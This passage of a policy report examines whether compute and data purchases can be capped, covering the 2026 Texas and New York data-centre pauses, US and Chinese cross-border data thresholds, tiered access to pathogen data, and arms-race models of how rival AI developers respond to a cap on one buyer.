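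Nobody expects developers to build everything they have requested. Some had filed requests for the same project at several places in Texas. A 2025 state law made applicants disclose such duplicates and prove that they controlled a site (Kern, 2026, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*). ERCOT also began to study projects in groups. To join the first, Batch Zero, most large users had to put up security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July (Mondaq, 2026, *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections And The ERCOT Batch Zero*). For a 500-megawatt site that is $25 million, or about 0.25% of the cost of 333,000 H200s at $30,000 each. A deposit of that size may deter speculators but not a serious AI company.

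On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT to audit every data centre in the queue before letting it connect. According to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026), data centres and cryptocurrency sites of 75 megawatts or more could not switch on until ERCOT had checked that they were eligible for Batch Zero. Seventeen projects were waiting only for this approval. Their combined peak demand was expected to reach 6,608 megawatts over five years, enough for about 4.4 million H200s.

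That figure is an upper limit on what the pause could have delayed directly, because it includes cryptocurrency sites and power that the owners did not plan to use for years. ERCOT tried to keep the audit from delaying later projects. It asked to include up to 23 of them, totalling about 8,800 megawatts, in its stability studies before it had finished checking them, so that they could still connect in the first half of 2027. The state's utility commission let ERCOT keep processing projects during the audit, according to the law firm Pillsbury. As with the chip orders in the earlier calculations, a review adds less delay if other work continues alongside it.

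The pause also left several ways to build:

- Sites of 25 to 75 megawatts could connect as before. In April ERCOT had counted 157 data-centre and cryptocurrency projects of this size, with a combined 8,766 megawatts. A 74-megawatt site could run about 49,000 H200s.
- Data centres with their own power were exempt if they did not connect to ERCOT's grid, as Jacobs, in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*, points out.
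- About 50 Texas counties, including El Paso, lie outside ERCOT's region. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) advised developers that projects there might escape the order.

The lawyers writing in Mondaq suggested that developers in a hurry consider starting up without an ERCOT connection. Kern, whose article is partly commentary, reports that the projects actually being built in Texas have their own power and a customer, and mentions a Chevron plant that will supply Microsoft without using the grid. But developers had begun doing this before August, so the pause at most strengthened an existing trend.

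In September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. This could have removed much of the exemption for data centres that supply their own power, because a gas-fired plant needs an air permit. Kern cites a report by two campaign groups that the state agency mailed preliminary approvals for three gas plants within days of the extension. The governor's press secretary said no permits had been approved. According to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a reprint of a Texas Tribune story, the agency suspended some construction permits that had gone through despite the order.

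The agency went back to normal reviews on 16 November, before ERCOT had published its findings. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* cites a Politico report that SpaceX soon received an air permit for a $24 billion data centre. ERCOT was due to file its audit on 10 December, and the commission was due to discuss it a week later, about four and a half months after the pause on connections began. By then Abbott had lost the November election, and the incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, had promised to impose her own moratorium when she took office in January.

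So far the Texas pause has been more useful for collecting information than for slowing construction. When the utility commission surveyed 377 data-centre companies before the audit, only 28 replied. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that about 95% of projects responded once companies could be refused a connection for not answering. The survey has more than 250 questions, so a government that wanted to know how many AI chips each site planned to install could easily add a question. But by 3 December only six of more than 400 projects had said they were open to releasing their individual answers.

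### New York's moratorium

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium on large data centres on 14 July 2026, for up to a year. According to National Law Review's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, the state's environmental department must pause most incomplete permit applications for data centres that could use 50 megawatts or more. The order does not cover local permits, or sites used mainly for research, education, manufacturing or medical care.

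The potential effect is large. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) reports that requests for nearly 12 gigawatts were waiting for grid connections in May, and that more than 8 gigawatts of this had joined the queue in 2025. But New York's queue may contain speculative requests too, and in the autumn Hochul put the number of pending applications at just 30.

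At least one developer seems to be treating the moratorium as a delay. Stream Data Centers wants to build a 500-megawatt site at an industrial park in the west of the state. The day after the order, *Plug Power announces land sale to Stream Data Centers* (Ashley, 2026) reported that a $142 million sale of land there would still go ahead, with a final deadline in March.

Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, warned in July that a 12-month pause would push investment out of the state. By late October it supported Hochul's order over a stricter bill the legislature had passed, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). The bill would lower the threshold to 20 megawatts and require data centres to produce their own energy. Hochul had until the end of the year to sign or veto it. At least 15 other states were considering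 a ban or moratorium. If several of them acted, developers would have fewer places to go.

The town of East Fishkill may have stopped the largest project. In June it passed a three-year moratorium that pre-empted a proposed one-gigawatt data centre, according to WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan* (2026). The site could have powered about 670,000 H200s. But the evidence for the project is an entry in the grid operator's queue, so the developer might never have built it, or may now build it elsewhere.

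### Local aims

None of these governments was trying to slow AI. Hochul cited utility bills, water supplies and noise. In the letter quoted by Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026), Abbott said he wanted affordable energy, a reliable grid and enough water, and praised Texas's leadership in technology. Singapore and Ireland were mainly worried about their grids and climate targets.

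The aim matters because it determines what a developer can do to win approval. It can install quieter fans, recycle its cooling water or bring its own power, and none of these reduces the number of chips. It can also pay for local benefits, and Hochul's administration suggests $1 million for every megawatt a data centre demands. A 50-megawatt site full of H200s would hold about $1 billion worth of chips, so a $50 million payment would add only about 5% to that cost. A government that wanted to slow AI would have to refuse even a quiet, water-efficient data centre with its own power plant, though officials in Texas or New York would probably welcome one.

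### What a limit in megawatts misses

The biggest gap in limits on electricity is that they don't restrict computation per watt. Leading AI chips have recently become about 40% more efficient each year, so the computing a megawatt supports doubles about every two years. The table shows how much computing the same power connection could support if its owner kept replacing old chips with the most efficient new ones.

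| Connection | H200s it supports today | Equivalent after two years | Equivalent after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW, threshold in New York's bill | 13,000 | 27,000 | 53,000 |
| 50 MW, threshold in New York's order | 33,000 | 67,000 | 133,000 |
| 75 MW, threshold in Texas | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 80 MW, Singapore's awards of 2023 | 53,000 | 107,000 | 213,000 |
| 500 MW, Texas example at full size | 333,000 | 667,000 | 1.3 million |

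A fixed limit on electricity could still hold back a fast-growing developer. If its needs grew at the rate used earlier for frontier training, the same power would cover only an eighth of them after two years, even with the more efficient chips.

But a shortage of power could also increase chip purchases. A company that can't get more power has a strong reason to replace its chips early, since that is the main way to get more computing from the site. It would then buy more new chips than a company that could add another building and leave the old chips running. The company could also move its websites and ordinary business software elsewhere and use the freed power for AI.

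Finally, the thresholds are too high to affect many serious training runs. A cluster of 10,000 H200s, large enough for such a run, needs about 15 megawatts, which is below every threshold in the table. A 10-megawatt threshold would bring that cluster under review, along with many data centres that have nothing to do with AI.

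## Can purchases of data be capped?

A cap on chips can work because each chip is in only one place. If Nvidia sells 10,000 H200s to one company, nobody else can use them unless the buyer rents them out. But a data seller can supply a second customer without taking anything from the first, and the extra copy costs almost nothing.

Even a very large data set can be easy to move. Evo 2, an AI model that predicts DNA sequences, learned from about 9 trillion base pairs, the letters of the genetic code, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. Each base pair is one of four letters and so takes up two bits. Eight bits make a byte, so the whole collection needs:

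9 trillion × 2 ÷ 8 = 2.25 trillion bytes

That is 2.25 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

Companies can also get around a per-buyer cap by copying data. If five companies may each buy 20,000 chips, they have 100,000 in total, however they share them. But if each buys a different 20 million documents, they can swap copies until every company has all 100 million. A cap on data purchases would therefore need a ban on sharing, and officials would have to detect files passing between companies.

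Data is also easier to buy early than chips are. Chips lose value in storage as better ones come out, but a developer can keep a data archive for years at little cost and use it in every model it trains.

### Web text and licensed archives

Developers gather most web text with crawlers, programs that visit pages and save them. Nobody sells them the text, so a purchase cap would not apply to it. A regulator could instead limit how much text a model is trained on, but that would be a limit on training runs, and only the developer would have the figures. Volume is also a poor measure of usefulness. A word limit would encourage developers to drop their worst text and keep the best, much as Japanese carmakers used their export allowance for better-equipped cars.

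Licensed archives are easier to count, because the publisher and the developer both keep copies of their contract. But a cap on licensed text would restrict only the companies that pay for it. A developer that copied similar pages without a licence could carry on, so the cap could reward the behaviour publishers most object to.

An exclusive licence acts as a private cap that sets every other developer's allowance at zero. It is expensive because the seller could supply several developers at almost no extra cost. If four developers would each pay $50 million a year for an archive, one that wants it alone has to offer more than $200 million a year. The discussion site Reddit licensed its users' posts to Google in 2024 and to OpenAI a few months later.

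Even an exclusive licence may not hold a rival back, because the rival may have copied the pages before the contract began or may find similar text elsewhere. Exclusivity probably matters most for material that was never on the open web, such as a company's customer-service calls, and for posts that people have yet to write. Companies usually keep these contracts confidential, so it is hard to measure how much the contracts limit rivals.

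A developer that can't get enough text can also generate some. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, that it writes. A model with 100 billion parameters would need about 2 × 10^23 operations to write a trillion tokens. At their theoretical maximum speed, 1,000 H100s could do that in a little over two days, though real systems are much slower.

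Synthetic text can't supply facts that the model generating it never learned, and a developer that uses it carelessly may train its next model on the last one's mistakes. It works better in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. A cap on bought data would give developers a reason to generate more synthetic text, but a cap on compute would limit how much they could generate.

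### The American thresholds for personal data

Governments can do more to regulate personal records, because hospitals, banks and app companies hold them privately. Since April 2025 the United States has restricted transfers of such data to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The Justice Department's *Data Security* describes these restrictions as "effectively export controls" and lists AI development among the uses they are meant to hinder.

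The restrictions apply above a size threshold that depends on the type of data. The Justice Department gives these figures:

| Type of data | Restrictions apply above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Three other kinds of molecular data, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial records | 10,000 people |
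| Certain identifiers, such as names linked to device numbers | 100,000 people |

The count covers the previous 12 months and includes anonymized and encrypted records. If a data set mixes several types of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies to the whole set.

Above the threshold, an American company may not sell or license the data to a buyer from one of the six countries. It may still hire a supplier or employee, or accept a large investment, from one of those countries if it follows federal security requirements. For genomes and the other molecular data, the ban covers those arrangements too. A company can apply for a licence to make an otherwise illegal transfer.

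Suppose an American sleep-tracking company sells health records on 6,000 users to a Chinese AI developer in March. That is below the threshold of 10,000 for health records, so the sale is legal. In November the developer asks for records on another 5,000 users. That would bring the 12-month total to 11,000, so the company must refuse. If the March records had also included the users' locations, the threshold would have been 1,000 and the first sale would have been illegal.

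The company must also report its refusal within 14 days, as National Law Review's *The DOJ’s Bulk Sensitive Data Rule* explains. These reports let officials see some of the demand the rule has blocked, which they couldn't see from completed sales alone.

The thresholds count people or devices, not the amount of data about each one. An app could record the locations of 1,000 phones every minute for a year, collecting about 526 million location points, and still be within the limit. A buyer that wants to study behaviour in detail might prefer this data to a single location for each of a million phones.

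The count can also miss purchases spread across several sellers. Officials add up transfers between the same American company and the same foreign recipient, according to the wording reproduced in UNC Greensboro's *Department of Justice Bulk Sensitive Data Regulations and Data Security Program*. A Chinese developer could therefore buy health records on 9,000 people from each of five American companies, or 45,000 in all. ByteDance and Tencent similarly obtained more chips through separate Nvidia and AMD licences.

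Deliberate evasion is illegal, and the Justice Department's *Data Security Program* (2025) confirms that the ban also covers people outside the United States. But five sellers that don't know about one another aren't trying to evade anything, and American prosecutors have little power over a buyer in China.

To prevent resale, the rule requires an American company that sells this kind of data to a European buyer to get a contractual promise that the buyer won't pass it on to the six countries. Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) gives examples of what counts as a sale. A self-driving-car company in the United States may not license bulk location data to its parent in one of the six countries for AI development. But an American scientist may share genomic data with a Chinese co-author if they exchange no money or other benefit.

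The rule does not cover lawfully public data, which includes much of what developers take from the web. A separate American law, passed in 2024, covers photographs, videos and private messages, which may be more useful than bank records for training a general AI model. That law applies only to transfers by third-party data brokers to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia.

### China's three steps

China regulates data leaving the country, wherever it is going. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024) set stricter requirements as the number of people whose data is exported rises. The count restarts on 1 January each year.

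| Ordinary personal data | Sensitive personal data | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 people | None | Exempt |
| 100,000 to 1 million | Under 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| 1 million or more | 10,000 or more | Government security assessment |

Operators of critical infrastructure and companies that export what the government has classed as "important data" must have an assessment whatever the number. The 2024 provisions let companies choose certification instead of the standard contract, but the detailed measures for certification took effect only in January 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *China's Data Outbound Rules Update* (2025).

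Suppose a Chinese language-learning app sends its users' account details and exercises to a foreign AI developer. By March it has sent data on 80,000 people, which requires no standard contract, certification or security assessment. By June the total is 300,000, so it must have signed the standard contract or obtained certification. To reach its goal of 1.2 million by October, it must pass a security assessment. If the data had included face scans of even 500 users, the app would have needed the contract or certification from the start.

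A passed assessment is valid for three years, and officials may extend it for three more. This resembles approval staged over time, but an AI developer can train several generations of models in three years.

The yearly reset also lets a company send ordinary data on 900,000 people in December and on another 900,000 in January without reaching the assessment threshold in either year. The American count always covers the previous 12 months, so it would combine the two for a total of 1.8 million. According to GMT8 Press, China's certification rules forbid companies to split their exports to avoid an assessment. Officials might therefore object, although the government itself wrote the reset into the thresholds.

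Neither China nor the United States caps the total. A Chinese company that passes its assessment can export data on tens of millions of people, and the Justice Department's rule generally doesn't cover an American company that gives data on any number of people to another American company. The thresholds determine which foreigners may have the data and on what terms. They do little to slow a developer that trains on its own country's records.

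### Proving what happened to a copy

An inspector who doubts a company's chip count can go and count the chips. Data is harder to check because the company may have deleted the files after training or kept a copy somewhere else, and the original owner still has everything it had before.

Mondaq's *The DOJ Bulk Data Security Program*, a commentary for companies, warns that investigators may ask who could have opened a data set 18 months earlier. Most access systems show only who can open it today. A contract may also forbid a supplier to see the records while a maintenance account still gives the supplier's staff access. The commentary advises companies to keep durable evidence of every permission, but this helps only if the company wants to comply, because the company controls the logs.

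A trained model makes the problem worse, because it may reveal some of its training data. In one Federal Register example, an online gambling company's algorithm can reveal the personal identifiers it was trained on. A foreign company's American subsidiary breaks the rule if it licenses the algorithm to obtain those identifiers for its parent. Investigators would have to prove that purpose, and the same licence could be legal for a buyer that only wanted the algorithm.

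Penalties may discourage some sellers. National Law Review's *Looming Class Action Litigation Risk and DOJ’s Bulk Sensitive Data Transfer Rule* puts the maximum civil penalty at $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is larger, and wilful violators can go to prison for up to 20 years. But penalties can't undo a transfer once the buyer has copied the file, so officials have to control data before the first transfer. With chips, they can still limit a buyer later by withholding the next delivery.

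### Tiers for pathogen data

Some researchers want to control a small amount of biological data in this way. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting new data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on how much the data might help an AI model design a virus that could cause a pandemic.

| Level | Main kinds of data | Access |
|---|---|---|
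| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and limits on download speed |
| 2 | How viruses cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Checks on identity, hardware keys and watermarks |
| 3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use, in a secure environment |
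| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses spread better, cause worse disease or escape immunity | Screening in advance and the closest monitoring |

The download limits are a true volume cap. They restrict how much each user can download in a given period, so someone with permission to study a few viruses can't quickly copy the whole database. They work because one organization controls access to the data and can count each download.

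The levels depend on a data set's risk rather than its size. A small table of dangerous mutations could be at Level 4 while millions of harmless bacterial genomes stay at Level 0. This avoids the main weakness of a cap on volume, but someone has to decide how dangerous each data set is. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent board that would write objective rules, with deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. They point out that existing committees for human genetic data can take months to decide on a request.

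The case for controlling data is stronger in biology partly because a biological model may be unable to recognize a dangerous request. Developers can train a chatbot to refuse some questions, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that models trained on biological sequences can't recognize a user's intent or refuse a request, so most of the protection has to come from outside the model.

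Good biological data is also harder to replace than text. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of a National Academies report, explains that high-quality data sets are scarce outside a few areas, such as protein sequences and structures. A laboratory may have to make and test thousands of viral variants to learn which mutations matter. A model can predict some of those results, but experiments are still needed to check the predictions. Bloomfield and colleagues put both measured and model-predicted protein structures at Level 1, so synthetic data would not automatically escape their controls.

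### What happens when developers leave the data out

ESM3, a model that generates proteins, did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses when its developers removed viral proteins from its training data. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants, and the resulting model was poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses.

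Bloomfield and colleagues describe a later experiment that shows how someone could partly reverse this. Researchers trained Evo 2 further on human-infecting viruses, then tested it on others it had not seen. It predicted their sequences better than the original model did, and it was better at identifying variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. Anyone with a freely available model and the missing data can therefore restore some of the ability its developers left out. This is the strongest argument for restricting access to the data as well as leaving it out of training.

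These experiments tested prediction, which is easier than designing a more dangerous virus that works in the real world. They also don't show which data matters most. In setting the five levels, Bloomfield and colleagues assumed that laboratory measurements of how viruses behave are especially dangerous, but some models predict a virus's fitness from genetic sequences alone. The researchers accept that they would have to revise the levels if models can learn enough from sequences, many of which are already public.

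Secrecy also reduces safety. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that if a state laboratory trains a model on its own viral data, outsiders can't easily judge what the model can do. A government that restricts its universities might then know less about its rivals.

The restrictions could also slow medical research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have worked in the first days of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, but access may be most useful in the days before officials agree that the outbreak is serious. The United States is also under pressure to share more data. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* recommends that Congress create a single entry point through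 which researchers can find high-quality biological data.

Even a strict system for pathogen data would barely affect the wider build-up of AI, though it would make one dangerous ability harder to acquire. Developers could keep buying chips and training general models at full speed. Jassi Pannu, one of the scientists behind the proposal, told Axios that off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT or Claude were not her concern (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026).

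### Where staged access can work

Staged access works best when researchers can analyze the data but can't take it away. Bloomfield and colleagues want the most sensitive data kept in trusted research environments, where an approved researcher submits a program to run on the data and staff check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY, a service in England, already does this with patients' health records.

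A data holder could add stages to such a system. The holder might first let a developer train on records about 10,000 patients, then examine the program's logs and the finished model. If the developer had tried to extract individual records, the holder could refuse access to records about the next 100,000 patients, and the developer would have no copy of the first set to keep training on.

The method is weakest if the developer can take the model away after the first stage, because the developer then keeps whatever the model has learned, and a later refusal stops only further learning. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore forbid users to export the raw parameters of models trained on the most hazardous data. The environment would then need enough chips to train and run the models, which would be expensive. Existing examples show that the method works for medical statistics, but they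 don't yet show that it works for very large training runs.

New pathogen measurements and private health records are the best candidates for staged approval because they come from a limited number of institutions, which can keep them in one place from the start. A continuing licence for news articles or forum posts is less suitable because each delivery gives the developer a permanent copy. The seller can still stop future deliveries if it finds misuse, but this matters most to a developer that needs fresh material. Staged approval isn't useful for public web text or leaked records, since the people a regulator would want to limit may already have them.

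## If one buyer is capped, do its rivals slow down?

A cap on one buyer slows its rivals only if they were buying chips to keep up with it. While chips are scarce, the cap may even help the rivals, because suppliers can sell them the chips that the capped company wanted.

### Sharing out scarce chips

Suppose the world's factories can make 10 million AI chips this year. Company A wants 5 million, and B and C want 4 million each, or 13 million in all. If suppliers fill the same share of every order, A gets about 3.85 million, and B and C get about 3.08 million each.

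Suppose a government caps A at 3 million chips. That leaves 7 million for B and C, which together still want 8 million, so they buy 3.5 million each. The factories sell 10 million chips either way, so the cap only moves about 850,000 of them from A to its rivals.

B and C will take up to 8 million chips between them, so the total falls only if A's cap is below 2 million:

total sold = the smaller of 10 million and (A's cap + 8 million)

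A cap on the supplier avoids this problem. If factories may sell only 8 million chips, the chips one company gives up are never made, so no other company can buy them. The table gives the results in millions.

| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 3.85 | 3.08 | 3.08 | 10 |
| A capped at 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 10 |
| A capped at 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Factories capped at 8 | 3.08 | 2.46 | 2.46 | 8 |
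| No cap, factories can make 13 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| A capped at 3, factories can make 13 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |

In the last two rows, chips are no longer scarce. The cap on A, which didn't change the total during the shortage, now reduces it by 2 million, provided B and C don't want more than before.

Real suppliers don't always share chips in proportion to orders. AI Central's *Sold Out* (2026), a newsletter article, reports that Samsung set quotas on some of its chip production lines and gave existing customers priority. If A were capped at 3 million chips and suppliers filled B's order before C's, B would get 4 million and C would get 3 million, so the total would still be 10 million.

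### Which input is scarce?

A shortage of processors, high-bandwidth memory or packaging can hold up the finished chip, and all three were short in 2026. AI Central reported in July that TSMC had sold out CoWoS, its advanced packaging process, for the rest of the year and had committed all the capacity on its 3-nanometre processor lines. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, likewise traced shortages at Nvidia and other chipmakers to TSMC's packaging and most advanced production lines.

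In September, Howell's *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (2026) described a memory shortage severe enough to affect other industries. The following month, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told reporters that demand still exceeded supply, according to *The Chip Shortage Just Got a 2027 Date Stamp* (2026), an article in the investment newsletter Money Morning. She also wanted more capacity for advanced processors.

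These reports suggest that the current market is closer to the first rows of the table than to the last two. They don't follow particular chips from a capped buyer to a rival, so reallocation is an inference from the shortage, though a reasonable one given the prices companies pay. AI Central reports that Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month to use 110,000 Nvidia chips, or about $8,400 per chip each month. At that price, chips that a capped company gives up are unlikely to stay unsold for long.

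A shortage of electricity could weaken this effect. If B and C each had power for only 3.2 million new chips, capping A at 3 million would reduce the total to 9.4 million. The projects waiting for grid connections in Texas suggest that some buyers are short of power.

The H200s that Beijing reportedly held up in Hong Kong are another exception. According to AI Central, every high-end AI chip that Nvidia or AMD ships to data centres goes through CoWoS packaging, so the 600,000 idle H200s had used packaging capacity that could have gone to chips for other buyers. A limit on delivery can therefore reduce the compute in use even during a shortage, at least until the supplier finds another customer.

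The shortage may not last. Uko (2026) reports in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* that Nvidia is committing billions of dollars to expand packaging, testing and other steps, with the new supply due in 2027 and 2028. Howell sees a risk that memory makers will build too much. A cap on one buyer could therefore appear to have no effect on total purchases in 2026 but still reduce them in 2028.

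### Richardson's arms-race equations

The example assumes that B and C want the same number of chips whatever A has. To study how countries respond to each other's weapons, Lewis Fry Richardson wrote two equations after observing the causes of the world wars. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, give them as:

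dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Applied to compute, the symbols mean:

- x is the compute held by the side that will be capped, and y is the compute held by its rival.
- dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which x and y change.
- k and l are how strongly each side reacts to the other's holdings.
- a and b are how strongly each side's own holdings hold it back, through running costs and the need to replace old chips.
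- g and h are each side's other reasons to buy. Richardson used them for hostility between countries, but for companies they could stand for commercial demand.

A cap holds x at some level X, so only the second equation matters. The rival stops growing when dy/dt is zero:

lX − by + h = 0

y = (lX + h) ÷ b

If X falls by 10, y therefore falls by 10 × l ÷ b. The values in the table are illustrative, not estimates. In each case, b is 1 and h is set so that the rival starts at 90.

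| l | h | Rival's level if X = 100 | Rival's level if X = 90 | Change in the two sides' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 90 | 85 | −15 |
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 | −10 |
| −0.2 | 110 | 90 | 92 | −8 |

With l at 0.5, the rival gives up half as much as the capped side. With l at zero, it doesn't react. With l between −1 and zero, it speeds up and overtakes the capped side, but the total still falls. With l at −1, the rival adds as much as the capped side gave up, so the total doesn't change. Richardson assumed that l was positive, so the rows with zero and negative l extend his model.

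The rival also needs time to adjust. If b is 0.2 a year, which is roughly right for chips that last five years, the rival completes about 18% of its adjustment in the first year. With l at 0.1, the rival would eventually fall by 5, as in the first row, but by less than 1 in the first year.

Capping one side can also stop a race that would otherwise escalate without limit. Without a cap, the two sides level off only if ab is greater than kl. If a and b are 1 and k and l are 1.2, each side's purchases provoke even larger ones from the other, and both keep growing. If x is then held at 100 and h is 10, the rival levels off at 130, which leaves the capped side 30 behind.

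Faria and Martynyuk add a delay between a change in holdings and the response to it. With a and b at 1 and k and l at 0.5, their formula gives a maximum delay of about 1.05 years, if one unit of time is a year. With a longer delay, the two sides' holdings swing up and down instead of settling. But the result assumes that each side reacts as late to its own holdings as to its rival's, and a company knows how many chips it has. If each side were late only in reacting to its rival, holdings would settle at these values however long the delay.

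### Reasons to slow down, carry on or speed up

The main argument for a positive l is that governments may buy chips for fear of falling behind. A government with that motive has less reason to buy if its rival is capped. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that China does not yet appear to be racing towards AI far beyond human ability, but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. On that view, China's l is small today but could grow. American restraint would do little to slow China now, but it might keep China from starting to race.

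The effect also depends on who imposes the cap. A US government limit on American companies might reassure the Chinese government, but a limit on Chinese purchases could increase hostility, and China would then want more chips however many the Americans had.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that keep developing a technology until each decides to stop for good. Further development raises profits but also the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low compared with the profit, a firm continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is high, it wants to stop only if its rival stops too.

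The model assumes that l is never negative, which means that a rival's progress never lowers the percentage gain from a firm's own progress. A rival's stopping therefore can't make it more rewarding for the firm to continue. The model also treats stopping as permanent, but a government can lift a cap.

Commercial demand is the main argument for an l near zero. Google's cloud business had about $460 billion in signed contracts that it had not yet fulfilled, according to AI Central. A company with that many orders needs chips to fill them, however many chips its rivals have.

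Demand could even make l negative, because customers that a capped company can't serve may go to its rivals. AI Central describes a similar case, in which Google told Meta in March that it couldn't supply all the capacity Meta wanted on Gemini, Google's AI model. Meta moved some of the work to its own model and sped up its building programme. Google was short of compute rather than capped, and Meta might have expanded anyway, but the case shows how a shortage at one company can lead another to build more.

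A rival may also see a chance to take the lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a leading country may pause from a position of strength, while one that is behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a later model in which firms can pause and start again. If the risk of disaster is high enough, the leader may pause while the follower races to catch up. Once they are level, both pause unless they are too far ahead of safety research. In this high-risk case, capping the leader would not slow the follower until it had caught up. If the risk is low, both firms race.

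This model has only two firms, and safety research advances at a fixed speed whatever they do. Development also has no direct cost in the model. A real follower has to pay for its chips and wait for delivery, so a chip shortage might hold it back even if it wanted to race.

### One lab slows down and two don't

Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, so their results can't show what happens when more than two compete. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI labs. Each chooses a fixed share of its compute to devote to making its AI more capable. A lab that reaches the most advanced AI sooner has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab would wipe out all three.

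Let Π be the value of the prize, B the value each lab keeps without winning it, and p a lab's chance of winning. Gan's payoff formula implies that a lab's reward for arriving slightly earlier is proportional to:

Πp(1 − p) ÷ (Πp + B)

When one lab slows down, each rival's chance of winning, p, rises. This has two opposite effects on the rival's incentive to speed up. As long as p is below one half, extra effort improves its chance by more than before. But its higher chance of winning also gives it more to lose in a catastrophe. The table quantifies the reward for speed.

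| Size of the prize | All three level (p = 1/3) | One lab slower (p = 0.4) | One lab out of the race (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Π = B | 0.167 | 0.171 | 0.167 |
| Π = 3B | 0.333 | 0.327 | 0.300 |
| Π = 10B | 0.513 | 0.480 | 0.417 |

When one lab holds back a little, its rivals speed up slightly if the prize is small and slow down if it is large. In Gan's main case (the middle row), rivals don't react to a very small change but slow down after a large one.

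More generally, when N labs are nearly level and one is capped, the others slow down if Π ÷ B is greater than N(N − 2). That threshold is zero for two labs, 3 for three and 15 for five. So restraint is less likely to spread when there are many labs, unless the prize is very large compared with what every lab would keep anyway.

Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if all three labs race and 6% if a common rule holds them all to the pace that is best for them as a group. If only one lab adopted that pace and the other two didn't react, his formula would give about 61%. He finds that the others would slow part of the way to that pace, so the risk in his model should be below 61% but still well above 6%. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures are useful for comparing policies, not for predicting risk.

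Gan considers labs that limit their research, but a purchase cap limits only the chips they can buy. In his starting case, a lab with 100 units of compute spends 50 on research, 5 on safety and 45 on customers. If a cap cut its compute to 80, it could still spend 50 on research by reducing customer services to 25. Its rivals would face the same race as before, and would probably gain some of its customers.

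### When rivals want fewer chips but buy more

During a shortage, rivals can want fewer chips without total sales falling. Suppose that in the first example B and C each want half a chip less for every chip that A loses. A cap of 3 million reduces A's purchases by about 850,000 chips, so B and C now want about 3.58 million each instead of 4 million. Together they want 7.15 million, but only 7 million are available, so factories still sell all 10 million chips.

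If the cap is 2.5 million, B and C want about 3.33 million chips each, and the total falls to about 9.15 million. Both companies want fewer chips than before, but each buys more than the 3.08 million it got before the cap, because the cap lets them buy more of what they want. Sales figures alone would therefore make it look as if they had sped up. To measure how rivals react, a government would need their unfilled orders as well as their purchases.

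### Chinese chip production

A capped buyer can also look for another supplier or help create one. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) points out that for its V3 and R1 models, DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a chip made for China to comply with earlier American controls. Using the H800 kept DeepSeek dependent on Nvidia. A stricter limit gives Chinese companies more reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers.

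*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a warning from research that Chinese companies were designing American parts out of their products or designing around the controls, and that this could make the controls less effective over time. It also cites a separate argument that controls may speed up Chinese progress because engineers learn to use limited compute more efficiently.

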